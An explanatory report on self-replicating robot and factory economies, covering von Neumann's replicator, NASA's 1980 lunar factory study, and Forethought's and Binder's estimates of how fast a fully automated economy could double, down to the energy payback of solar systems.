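# Self-replicating robot and factory economies run by superhuman AI: how fast they could grow and whether people could keep up

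## What a self-replicating industrial economy is

A self-replicating industrial economy is one whose mines, power plants, factories and robots can together produce another set of the same, with machines doing all of the work. No such economy exists. Mathematicians and engineers have studied the idea since the 1940s, first as a problem in logic and later as a way to build industry on the Moon. More recently, interest has turned to whether machines might take over all the work of making machines if AI systems became better than people at science and engineering and could operate robots. Writers who take that prospect seriously disagree about how fast such an economy would grow and whether people could still understand and direct it.

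The scenario assumes superhuman AI and full automation, neither of which exists today. Superhuman AI does all cognitive work, including research and engineering, better than the best human experts. Full automation means that machines do every physical and cognitive task that production requires. Superhuman AI may not bring full automation immediately. For example, an AI system might design an excellent mining robot years before anyone has built enough of them to work the mines.

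### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to seriously study whether a machine could copy itself. There were reasonable grounds to think it could not. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, so each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a NASA study, records another objection, an infinite regress. To copy itself, a machine needs a description of itself. The description is part of the machine, so it must contain a description of the description, and so on.

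In lectures in 1949, von Neumann described a machine that could copy itself, made of three units and a tape. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on such machines, explains how they work together. Unit A can build any machine X from a tape, Φ(X), that holds X's coded description. Unit B copies tapes. Unit C, the controller, has B duplicate Φ(X) and A build X, then attaches a copy of the tape to X and releases it. When X is the machine itself, (A + B + C) with the tape Φ(A + B + C) produces another (A + B + C) with its own Φ(A + B + C).

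The machine avoids the regress by using the tape in two ways. The builder follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it mark by mark without interpreting it. The tape therefore has to describe only the three units, not itself, because the new machine gets its tape from the copier. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, following it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

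If the tape also describes another device, D, the machine makes D as well as a copy of itself, much as a factory might make goods as well as more factories. If the description of D is changed, every later generation makes the altered device. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, stresses that von Neumann wanted this capacity for inherited change and thought replication alone was trivial, since crystals do it. He concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can make only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can make machines as complex as themselves or more so.

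The supply of parts is the weak point in von Neumann's design for anyone who wants to build it. He imagined his machine in a "sea" of ready-made components, which it picked up, identified and joined. If the components are elaborate enough, replication becomes trivial. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into a second robot that is complete except for the fuse.

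### The lunar factory of 1980

A team at NASA's 1980 summer study, held at the University of Santa Clara, proposed a factory that would start from lunar soil and sunlight instead of ready-made parts. Paving robots would lay a platform and mining robots would dig. A chemical plant would separate the soil into usable materials, and a fabrication section would cast and machine parts for robots to assemble. The factory would also have a warehouse, transport vehicles, repair robots, a central computer and a roof of solar cells. The initial "seed" would weigh 100 tonnes, very roughly the lunar payload of four Apollo missions, and unfold into a disc 120 metres across. One reason the team didn't make the seed smaller was that some of the chemical equipment was already close to the smallest size at which it would work efficiently.

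The team assumed a replication time of one year so that the design could proceed, and called this figure a "strawman". It then estimated, subsystem by subsystem, how much equipment would produce 100 tonnes of its own components in a working year. The total was between 63 and 146 tonnes, drawing between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts. The mass range includes the 100-tonne seed, so the estimate is consistent with the one-year assumption, but this was a weak check. The estimate for the chemical plant alone ran from 15 to 76 tonnes, and the team described its figures as crude and the design as a proof of principle.

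### Closure

Closure is the share of a system's parts, materials and energy that it can produce without outside supply. Freitas and Gilbreath also count information, meaning the ability to command and control every process involved. The factory must be able to make each kind of part, in large enough quantities and fast enough.

Designers approach closure by finding a part the factory cannot make and adding a machine to make it. But that machine may contain other parts the factory cannot make. Suppose each missing part adds, on average, *m* more to the list. The total for each original part is then 1 + *m* + *m*² + …, which converges to 1/(1 − *m*) if *m* is below one and otherwise grows without limit. The final list is twice as long as the original if *m* is 0.5 and ten times as long if *m* is 0.9.

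Full closure is certainly possible at some size, because people and machines on Earth already make every machine they use without deliveries from elsewhere. The NASA team did not know how small such an economy could be.

The figure often attached to the lunar factory, 90 to 96 percent closure, came from earlier studies of particular space-manufacturing schemes, none of which replicated. The missing 4 to 10 percent were "vitamin parts", light things that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The team's own calculation dealt only with chemical elements and estimated how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory must process for each kilogram of product. More than 90 percent closure required between 2 and 14 kilograms. Complete closure required 45 kilograms if the factory used only the 18 elements in the team's design, and 2,984 if it used the 84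 elements in a list drawn from American industrial consumption. The numbers would differ for ores on Earth, but there too the last few percent can require processing far more material than all the rest. The team thought it might well be cheaper to import them.

Imports can limit how fast a self-replicating system grows. A 100-tonne system with 95 percent closure needs 5 tonnes from outside for each copy. Ten doublings turn one system into 1,024. The 1,023 new copies require 5,115 tonnes of imports, about half of them in the last doubling. If outside suppliers can keep doubling their deliveries, growth continues at the same pace. But suppose they can deliver only 50 tonnes a year, nobody stockpiles, and a doubling would otherwise take one year. The system doubles four times, to 16, and then adds only ten copies a year, so after ten years there are 76 systems instead of 1,024. Raising closure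 to 97.5 percent increases that only to 132. As long as any import is essential and its supply is fixed, better closure delays the slowdown but doesn't prevent it.

A system can start without full closure and work towards it. *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, a later proposal for the Moon, begins with equipment that people operate remotely and that cannot fully replicate itself. Each generation makes more of the next one's parts on site, until nothing has to come from Earth. The proposal estimates, from simple modelling, that as little as 12 tonnes of equipment would have to be landed over about 20 years. On Earth, the ordinary human economy could supply a small system's missing parts for a long time. The system would run short once it needed more chips or bearings than the rest of the economy could make.

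### Robots, factories and the people among them

Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) uses its title to mean accelerating growth driven by robots and factories that build more and better robots and factories. It considers it more plausible that many kinds of machine in many factories would make parts for one another, so that the whole system replicates although no single machine can. It considers a single robot that builds a copy of itself unlikely. A humanoid robot that assembles other humanoids from delivered motors and chips replicates only in a weak sense, because a self-replicating system must also make the motors, chips, steel and electricity.

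Today that system includes people. Freitas and Gilbreath describe an industrial nation as a self-replicating "organism" of humans and machines, in which machines have taken over more and more of the work. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, points out in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that removing every human worker from any major sector would still cut its output to zero. Tractors, for example, multiply what farmers grow but need farmers to run them. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point when machines in a sector could first produce anything on their own, and "supremacy" for the point when removing the humans would raise output.

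Cotra proposed the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems that, together with the chips, power plants, mines and robots that support them, could go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. She says present systems clearly lack the capabilities for this. Capability alone would not be enough, because AI that could in principle build and maintain power plants might still fail to keep the grid running if people had been doing that work by hand until they died.

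An economy can grow rapidly without being self-sufficient, because human labour can be one of its imports. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, discuss an economy of millions of robots in which a few people fill the gaps, wearing cameras and earpieces so that AI can direct them. Cotra asks whether thousands of people might be enough. Lee thinks the number would be far larger, because the odd jobs that robots cannot do are scattered across every mine, logging site and telephone pole, and somebody has to be there to do them. In terms of the worked case, they disagree about how large the missing few percent is and how hard it would be to deliver.

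### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows at a continuous rate *g* per year doubles every 0.693/*g* years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. An economy growing at 3 percent a year doubles in 23 years. According to Forethought, the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, which means it grew at about 12 percent a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses von Neumann's separate model of economic growth to calculate a rate of 0.61 for American industry, which means a doubling every 1.1 years.

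Small differences in growth rate compound into large differences in output, as the lunar study shows. If each factory builds its own replica, and the replica starts work only when complete, the number of factories doubles every working year. After ten working years, the first spent on setup, there are 512 factories producing 51,200 tonnes a year. If all the factories instead work together on one replica at a time, each replica starts work sooner. Reaching *N* factories then takes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*N* years, and their number grows about 2.72-fold a year. Ten working years now give 12,367 factories producing 1.2 million tonnes a year. The study's claim that the factory could match the annual industrial output of all humanity after 18 years depends on this faster schedule. Simple doubling gives 13 million tonnes a year at that point, less than half a percent as much. The study's table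 counts two calendar years for every working year.

Both schedules are exponential growth at a steady rate, so every doubling takes the same time. The growth rate can also rise. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take about four and a half years, and any finite number takes less than five. Taken literally, the system would become infinitely large by the end of the fifth year, so something must break the pattern before then.

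The growth rate can also fall. The lunar study reports a geometrical argument that identical units spreading over a plane eventually enclose one another, leaving only those near the edge with room to copy themselves. The number of units then grows with the square of elapsed time, unless the enclosed units can ship their products outwards. The Moon would be full at about three billion seed factories, fewer than 32 doublings from one.

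Calling this growth "recursive" can mean two things. One is that machines make more machines, which by itself gives a steady growth rate if technology stays the same and resources are ample. The other is that AI may also improve the machines' design, which can raise the rate. Forethought reasons that if robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles. Every later copy carries the improvement, as it would a change to von Neumann's tape. The NASA team had the same thing in mind when it wrote that successors to the first lunar factory need not be exact copies.

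### Speed and understanding

How well people could understand such an economy depends on more than how fast it grows. If all 1,024 systems in the worked case followed one unchanged design, an engineer who understood the first would understand the rest, even if the ten doublings took ten weeks, though there would be many systems to monitor. But if an economy doubled every 23 years, an ordinary rate of growth, and superhuman AI replaced each worn-out plant with one that relied on principles no engineer had learned, people would understand less of the economy every year.

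Replication also doesn't require anyone to understand the process. An old objection to von Neumann's project was that a machine would have to comprehend itself before it could copy itself, but his machine copies itself by following its tape. People can stay in charge of such a machine or leave it alone. The lunar study allowed for a factory that workers on Earth would operate remotely, one whose computers would handle routine work while people supervised, and one with no human direction. But the speed of growth and people's understanding do affect each other through design. An economy that only copies itself grows at a steady rate, and people can keep studying the same machines. If it keeps redesigning itself, it may grow at an increasing rate while people's knowledge of it goes out of date.

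## The case that a fully automated economy would double about every year

The world's physical output takes decades to double, although a company can build a large factory in a year or two. People who expect much faster growth attribute the slow pace to a shortage of workers, since there is little point in building a second factory if nobody is free to staff it. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) observes that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. If robots could do all the work, factories could make more workers, and nearly all output could go back into growth.

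Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses American national accounts to estimate that a fully automated economy would double about every year. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar had already reached about the same figure by rougher methods in Forethought's May 2025 note on the industrial explosion. The two estimates are not independent, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with pointing them to one of their methods.

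### From AI-directed workers to nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to transform cognitive work before it transforms industry. Cognitive tasks leave more records for AI to learn from, and a company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system once it has trained one, whereas millions of robots would take years to make. They therefore think industry would at first grow through human labour directed by AI. AI would watch and advise each worker, much as in the economy Cotra and Lee discuss, and could use recordings of the work to improve whole factories and coordinate large projects.

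They estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Bringing ordinary manual workers up to the level of the best would double output, and running every firm as well as the best firms would triple it. Output would double again as office workers moved into manual jobs after AI took over their own. Together these gains multiply to twelve, which they round down to ten.

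Some evidence supports the first two factors. Studies of mostly manual jobs imply that a worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 to 1.9 times the average, if productivity follows a normal distribution. Firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. Davidson and Hadshar offer no data for the last factor. Multiplying the three factors also counts some gains twice, since a firm may be productive partly because it employs good workers. And doubling the number of workers won't double output if the machines are already fully used. One reader of the note thought the estimate might be too low, because the very best workers may be much further above the average than a normal distribution implies.

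Workers directed by AI would eventually reach the limits of what people can do. AI-controlled robots and other machines would then gradually take over physical work until all of it was automated. Many of the early robots might be humanoid, because today's equipment suits human bodies. Later ones could take whatever shape worked best.

Davidson and Hadshar call the last stage nanotechnology, very small machines that build things atom by atom. They reason that small things copy themselves faster than large ones, as bacteria do, partly because they have more surface per gram through which to absorb material. Replication might then take days or weeks, but this depends on inventions nobody has made, whereas the yearly doubling uses present-day physical technology. They do not think any stage is inevitable, since people could decide to stop. One of them later accepted that AI might skip the robot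 stage.

### How soon factories and robots would pay for themselves

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. One compares what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. A factory worth $1 billion that produces $1 billion of new factories and machines a year could double itself in a year. American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. (The note prints "billion" instead of "trillion" for both figures, but the ratio is the same.)

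They then adjust the two-year figure. They see only a minor problem in the long construction times of complex factories, often more than a year, because ambitious companies have built large ones faster. The figure also leaves out the cost of labour, very roughly half the total today. They expect robots to cost less than people and the benefit of round-the-clock operation to outweigh the remaining labour cost. They also suppose that much better management by AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

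That last factor is a judgement. They started with the gains they expect from directed workers and better firms, then reduced the figure because new factories are hard to build quickly. But the starting figure of two years may be a little high, because it ignores compounding. Capital that produces its own value in 2.1 years and puts new machines to work immediately grows at a rate of 0.48 a year and doubles in 1.4 years. If a tenth of it wears out each year, it doubles in 1.8 years. The ratio therefore supports a doubling time of one and a half to two years even if AI manages factories no better than people do.

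The other estimate is based on how quickly a robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night could cover three shifts, and good direction might make it twice as productive as an average worker, so it could do $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short. The price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the owner can spread the factory's cost over perhaps ten years. An economy that doubles in one year must recover that cost in one year, so the charge is ten times as large. Doubling in five months would also require builders to finish factories in weeks. These problems become small at a doubling time of about two years, so Davidson and Hadshar raise their estimate to between one and two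 years. They then halve it because they assume that half the cost of a robot pays for human cognitive work that AI would do instead.

The note gives this second estimate less weight, with good reason. The estimate values a robot's work at a human wage, and that wage would fall as robots became plentiful. The note also mentions that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in number about every two years. But a single product can grow quickly by drawing materials, machines and workers from the rest of the economy, and a whole economy cannot. The note's main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years".

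### Von Neumann's growth model

Binder avoids the problem of wages by asking what industries need from one another. He uses the growth model that von Neumann published in English in 1945. The model divides an economy into sectors and specifies, for each one, what a dollar of output uses up, how much equipment the sector must have, and how fast that equipment wears out. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which such an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it makes.

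At that rate every sector grows equally fast. If steel output grew more slowly than everything else, the other sectors would eventually run short of steel, and if it grew faster, unused steel would pile up. The fastest-growing economy therefore has a fixed mix of industries as well as a fixed growth rate.

An invented economy with only two sectors, materials and machines, shows how the calculation works. Equipment in both sectors wears out at 5 percent a year.

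| To produce $1 a year of | Materials used up each year | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | $0.20 | $1.00 |
| Machines | $0.40 | $0.80 |

Suppose the economy makes $100 of machines a year. Making them uses $40 of materials. The materials sector must produce $50, because it uses a fifth of its own output. It needs $50 of machines, and the machine makers need $80, so the economy has $130 of machines in all. Wear destroys $6.50 of them each year, so the $100 of new machines adds $93.50 to the stock, which grows at 93.5/130, or 0.72 a year. The economy doubles in 0.96 years.

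Suppose that half the new machines go to consumption. That leaves $50 worth, of which $6.50 worth replace worn-out machines. The stock grows at 43.5/130, or 0.33 a year, and doubles in 2.1 years. Halving investment more than doubles the doubling time because replacement still takes $6.50.

The same method can estimate how much other obstacles would slow growth. If poorer ores forced the materials sector to use twice as many machines, the economy would double in 1.4 years instead of 0.96, with all output reinvested. If every new machine instead took three months to start work, the doubling time would be 1.14 years, and the economy would grow 16 percent during those three months.

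With hundreds of sectors the arithmetic needs a computer, but the idea is the same. Let *x* be the list of what every sector produces. Binder solves

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *A* records the goods that production uses up, *D* the replacement of worn-out equipment, *B* the equipment each sector needs and *g* the growth rate. A mathematical result called the Perron–Frobenius theorem ensures that only one growth rate goes with a mix in which every sector produces something.

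### The figures for American industry

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts by Binder, applies the model to the United States. For each industry, he takes purchases from the official input-output table for 2017, along with the stock of equipment and buildings and the rate at which they wear out. He adds public roads, water systems and power utilities, which industry relies on but doesn't own.

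Binder's calculation has 398 sectors, although his August 2026 article refers to 402 industries, the number in the official tables. Those tables list commodities in the rows and industries in the columns, and the two lists do not match exactly. The model must have the same sectors in both, so Binder keeps only the 398 commodities whose codes also appear among the industries. He then adds two sectors, for robots and computing.

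In the fastest-growing mix of these sectors, construction rises from its present 4.7 percent of output to 19.5 percent and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent, while most consumer goods and services shrink. Binder estimates that this shift would take several years, so the economy would not start doubling yearly immediately after full automation.

The next table gives his annual growth rates. Each row adds a cost to those in the row above, and each column is for a different level of plant use.

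| | As plants run now | Full capacity within existing shifts | Around the clock, with stops for upkeep | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robot and computing costs | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With higher mining and fuel costs | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| With consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

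Binder expects automated plants to run at a level between those in the last two columns. Counting every cost except consumption, the economy would double in 9 to 14 months. With consumption included, doubling would take 1.2 to 2.2 years. It would take three years if plants ran only as much as they do now.

He assumes that equipment wears out with age, regardless of use. If wear rose with use, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower with round-the-clock operation and 9 points lower with no stops at all. Running every plant without a break raises the growth rate from 0.61 to 1.38, which implies that existing equipment could produce little more than twice what it does now. The rest of the tenfold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect from directed workers would need better processes or more equipment.

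#### Robots and computing

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that machines could replace workers cheaply. Binder assumes that a mass-produced robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people because it runs almost nonstop. He also assumes that a server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers. The 130-worker figure relies on researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and his plausible range spans a factor of 10,000.

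If robots and computing cost ten times as much, growth with round-the-clock operation falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and the doubling time rises from about 11 months to 18. Binder writes in the August article that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect growth, but the effect is large in his own figures. The test also covers only part of Carlsmith's range, so AI that needs much more computing could slow growth further. Cheaper AI would speed growth only a little, because at the central estimate the main limit is already the supply of ordinary machines and buildings.

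#### Ores and energy

As an economy grows, miners have to turn to poorer deposits. *The AI Industrial Explosion* tests the effect of this by increasing the amount of equipment that mining needs per unit of output. For most metals, it makes little difference. Iron, for example, is abundant, and even the poorest iron ores contain about half as much metal as the richest.

Copper has the tightest supply of the bulk metals. The average ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent today, and halving the grade doubles the rock that must be processed per tonne of copper. Binder estimates that an economy ten times the present size would be mining ore with 0.15 percent copper, using 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper. An economy that doubled every year would reach that size in a little over three years. Below about 0.1 percent, copper no longer forms separate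 grains in the rock, and extracting it takes at least a hundred times as much energy. Binder accepts that his extrapolation probably breaks down near that point. However, aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, and Binder estimates that poorer metal ores in total would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings.

Energy matters more. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's recoverable oil. There is enough coal to continue, but Binder thinks that burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. He therefore calculates growth rates for an all-electric economy, using costs projected for 2030. With round-the-clock operation, and before accounting for delays and consumption, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.50 if all the power is nuclear, or to 0.45 if it comes from solar panels with four hours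 of battery storage.

The table of results does not reflect a fall that large. In it, doubling the equipment needed for mining and drilling, which Binder intends to cover both poorer ores and the switch to renewable energy, lowers growth only to 0.70. That is close to his figure of 0.68 for solar power with no storage, but factories that ran all night would need more than four hours of storage. The later rows therefore look too high for an economy that has already doubled twice and given up fossil fuels. In the August article Binder puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than one, which fits his detailed figures better. Those figures come from appendices that he wrote with heavy help from AI and describes as less polished than the main text.

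#### Delays

Steel in a half-built factory produces nothing. This matters little at ordinary growth rates, but an economy growing at 0.8 a year more than doubles during a two-year building project. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Builders add materials throughout construction, so the average delay is about half the building time, and six months corresponds to a year of construction. Most factories now take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

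The result doesn't depend much on this choice. With average delays of six months for equipment and two years for structures, growth would still be 0.46 a year, so the economy would double in 18 months. Longer delays tie up a larger share of the economy's capital, but they don't set a minimum doubling time.

A reader of the Forethought note raised mines as a harder case. A typical mine takes more than ten years to go from exploration to a feasibility study, then 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years to build. One of its two authors replied that robots could still double every year if builders opened eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle. This works for construction, as long as mines remain a small part of total cost. It works less well for exploration, because at one doubling a year, a ten-year search would have to find deposits for an economy about a thousand times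 as large as when the search began. An automated economy would need to explore faster or rely on known deposits for its first several doublings.

#### Consumption

People would also want to use some of what the machines made. To allow for this, *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a standard model in which a planner weighs consuming now against consuming more later. The planner's preferred growth rate is (*g* − *ρ*)/*θ*, where *g* is the von Neumann rate, *ρ* is the rate at which the planner discounts the future and *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Most estimates of *θ* lie between 1 and 2. In Binder's illustration, allowing for consumption cuts growth by 40 to 50 percent. In a simpler calculation in his August article, an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months.

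He thinks competition would keep reinvestment high. If two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.80 a year, and one consumed half its output while the other reinvested everything, the second would be producing twice as much as the first after two years. But the Forethought note's estimate assumes people reinvest everything, as one of its two writers acknowledged. If they kept reinvesting only about 20 percent, as they do today, each doubling would take five times as long. In the invented economy it would take nearly seven times as long, because replacing worn-out machines would use up a third of that smaller investment.

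#### Other countries

The American figure is fairly typical. *The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that does not include China, using coarser tables with 45 sectors. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data are unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The rate for the United States is 0.54, compared with 0.61 in the detailed calculation.

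All of these calculations are based on present-day production methods, which suit an economy where labour is expensive. Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that methods chosen for cheap machine labour would allow faster growth.

### What the yearly doubling depends on

The calculation depends on full automation but not on superhuman AI, since Binder assumes only AI that can do what people can do at a competitive cost. In the August article he argues that such AI would soon do physical work too, because an AI that could do every job done at a computer could also control a robot. He doesn't think the hardware is the obstacle. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used them to build structures underwater and perform surgery. These examples show that a machine under skilled control can do difficult work, but not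 that robots could do every job in a mine or on a building site as cheaply and reliably as people.

Binder also considers nearly complete automation, where people still have to do one task in 20. Workers could leave the other 19 tasks and move to the remaining one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of people. That is a little over four doublings, and Binder expects AI to automate the last tasks in that time. But this works only if former office workers and drivers can do the remaining work, wherever it has to be done. If only a few specialists can do it, growth slows much sooner, as it does with any import in fixed supply.

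#### Physical output and GDP

Binder measures physical output, and doubling it would not necessarily double gross domestic product (GDP). Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by weighting the growth of each good or service by its share of spending. Suppose machine-made goods double in a year but account for only a tenth of spending, because they have become so cheap, while human services do not grow. Real GDP then rises by about 7 percent. The economist Phil Trammell made a related point when he told Epoch AI, an organisation that researches AI trends, that "real GDP is not a quantity".

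The difference would be smaller while the economy was reinvesting most of its output, since GDP includes investment. Even so, a forecast of modest GDP growth doesn't by itself contradict Binder's result. He defends his measure by arguing that military power and material abundance depend on how much people build, whatever it costs.

#### Suppliers that nobody can replace

Each of Binder's 398 sectors may contain thousands of products, but the model treats a sector's output as one good that more equipment can always increase. This might be a problem in industries such as chipmaking. According to the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023), only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could then make logic chips below 10 nanometres on a commercial scale (the figure indicates how advanced the manufacturing process is). An input-output table records what the chip industry buys and sells, but not what these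 three firms know that others don't, or how long a fourth would take to learn it.

Binder's figures suggest that the economy could spend far more on chips, since data centres make up only 0.5 percent of output in his fastest-growing mix. But spending more won't necessarily speed up a supplier whose work depends on scarce skill or slow trial and error, although superhuman AI might solve that problem too. More detailed tables wouldn't show whether a particular factory is irreplaceable. Moving from 45 sectors to 398 did raise the American growth rate, because the coarser tables average fast-growing industries with slow ones.

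#### Possible or likely

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible, but thinks we can learn very little from it about how likely one is. The closest thing to a reply is in the introduction to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. He accepts that they may be right about that, but calls it "a claim about technology rather than economics".

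The reply is reasonable up to a point. Someone who accepts full automation and still expects growth of 3 percent a year has to explain where the output goes, and construction delays and poorer ores aren't nearly enough to explain it. But Grilo's objection still holds, because an input-output table from 2017 contains no information about whether robots will ever be able to do all the work. Binder notes that his result is in line with several earlier estimates, the oldest of them a 2001 model of growth with machine intelligence by the economist Robin Hanson. All of these estimates assume full automation, so their agreement isn't evidence that it will happen.

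*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century at about even. It calls growth explosive when world GDP in a year exceeds its previous peak by at least 30 percent. The review warns against high confidence in this estimate, partly because the models behind it have never been tested at growth rates anywhere near that high.

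## The case that better technology would cut the doubling time to weeks

The estimate of a yearly doubling is based on automated factories using the same methods as American factories did in 2017, with robots in place of workers. Superhuman AI could improve the methods too. If it found a way to build a power plant with half the steel, the steel saved could go into a second plant, and the whole economy would grow faster. People who expect doubling times of weeks think such redesigns could speed up growth a great deal before reaching physical limits.

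Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how quickly energy equipment could reproduce itself if engineers designed it for that purpose. Forethought extrapolates from how fast production costs have fallen.

### Faster growth from known methods

Companies chose today's production methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. Neither would be true in a fully automated economy that doubled every year. Before considering new technology, Binder therefore estimates how fast such an economy could grow if its producers chose again from methods that industry has already used.

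Some costs exist only because people do the work. If a mining company buys lunch for its workers, the lunch appears in the input-output table as a cost of producing ore. An automated mine would need no lunches, payroll department or drivers' cabs. The biggest saving would be on offices. Removing these costs raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, and Binder is more confident of this change than of the others.

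Durability would also be worth little in a fast-growing economy. If the economy doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years ends its life in an economy a billion times as large, where it adds almost nothing to total output. It would be better to build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, but it is unclear how much cheaper they could be. Binder's upper estimates come from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which assessed each type of equipment without measurements.

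Binder expects robots and computing to replace a worker for about 8 percent of the present wage, so factories could use more labour and less specialised machinery. He expects much smaller gains from better management by AI than Forethought does. A plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs, but he thinks AI could close only a third of that gap. About half of the gain would come from saving labour, which would already be cheap.

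Older production methods might also shorten the doubling time. Since 1947, American industry has replaced workers with machines, and the growth rate it could reach with free labour has more than halved. Binder gives the example of an old steel mill that employs fifty workers but needs less equipment per tonne than a modern mill with five, which would be an advantage if robots did the work. He compares the products of 97 sectors with those in tables from 1947, 1963, 1972 or 1987, and has a computer pick the cheapest method from any year.

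| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2017 | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without costs that exist only for human workers | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also with better management, cheaper equipment and more labour | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months |
| Without costs for human workers, plus old methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Old methods for all 97 sectors, with better management and cheaper equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

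From results like these, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. All the rates assume that people reinvest everything and that builders always match the fastest construction times ever achieved. He did not recalculate the effect of poorer ores for the new mix of methods.

Construction delays matter more as growth speeds up. Suppose equipment produces its own value *a* times a year and new equipment takes *L* years to start work. The growth rate *g* satisfies *g* = *a*e^(−*gL*). If *a* is 1 and the delay is six months, the economy grows at 0.70 a year. Making the equipment ten times as productive would raise the rate only to 2.65, compared with 10 if there were no delay. An economy that already has very productive machines therefore gains more from building them faster than from making them more productive.

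### Energy payback time

The rates in the table also depend on fossil fuels. With today's solar panels, the fastest possible growth would be 0.48 a year, or a doubling every 17 months, even leaving out the costs that exist only for human workers. Solar power is by far the slowest part of that economy to reproduce itself, so Binder next asks how much faster it could do so.

He uses the energy payback time, the time a machine needs to produce as much energy as it took to build it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. Even if nothing else limited growth, an economy that ran on such panels could grow by at most a tenth a day, doubling every seven days. Today's panels have a payback time of about a year.

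Engineers could shorten the payback time by using less energy to make each kilogram of material or by using fewer kilograms. The main metals offer little room to save energy per kilogram, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum that thermodynamics allows, and decades of effort have barely changed this. Binder's design therefore saves energy mostly by using less material.

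His panel is a plastic film, much like the sheeting farmers spread over soil, that robots would unroll on the ground and staple down. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre. It contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The panel has to last only one year, whereas today's last about 25. At a sunny site it would deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre, counting nights. Making a square metre of the panel alone takes 4.1 megajoules, which it would generate in 28 hours.

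But an economy needs power at night, and not all its factories can be next to the panels. Binder adds power converters, batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron, and 1,000 kilometres of aluminium cable on steel towers. This raises the payback time to 10.4 days. Nearly two-thirds of the energy now goes into electrical equipment, mostly for transmission.

The factories that make all this also take energy to build. In an ordinary economy that hardly matters, because a smelter spreads the energy over decades of output. In an economy that grows at a rate of *g* per day, the average machine is only 1/*g* days old, so each tonne of aluminium must carry a larger share. Binder estimates that the factories add 154*g* days to the payback time. Since growth cannot exceed one divided by the payback time, the fastest rate satisfies

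*g* × (10.4 + 154*g*) = 1

which gives *g* = 0.054 a day. The payback time is then about 19 days, of which eight are for the factories, and the energy system doubles every 13 days. Construction and processing delays raise this to 16.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time of the energy system |
|---|---|
| Energy to make and install the grid | 7 days |
| The same, with processing delays | 9 days |
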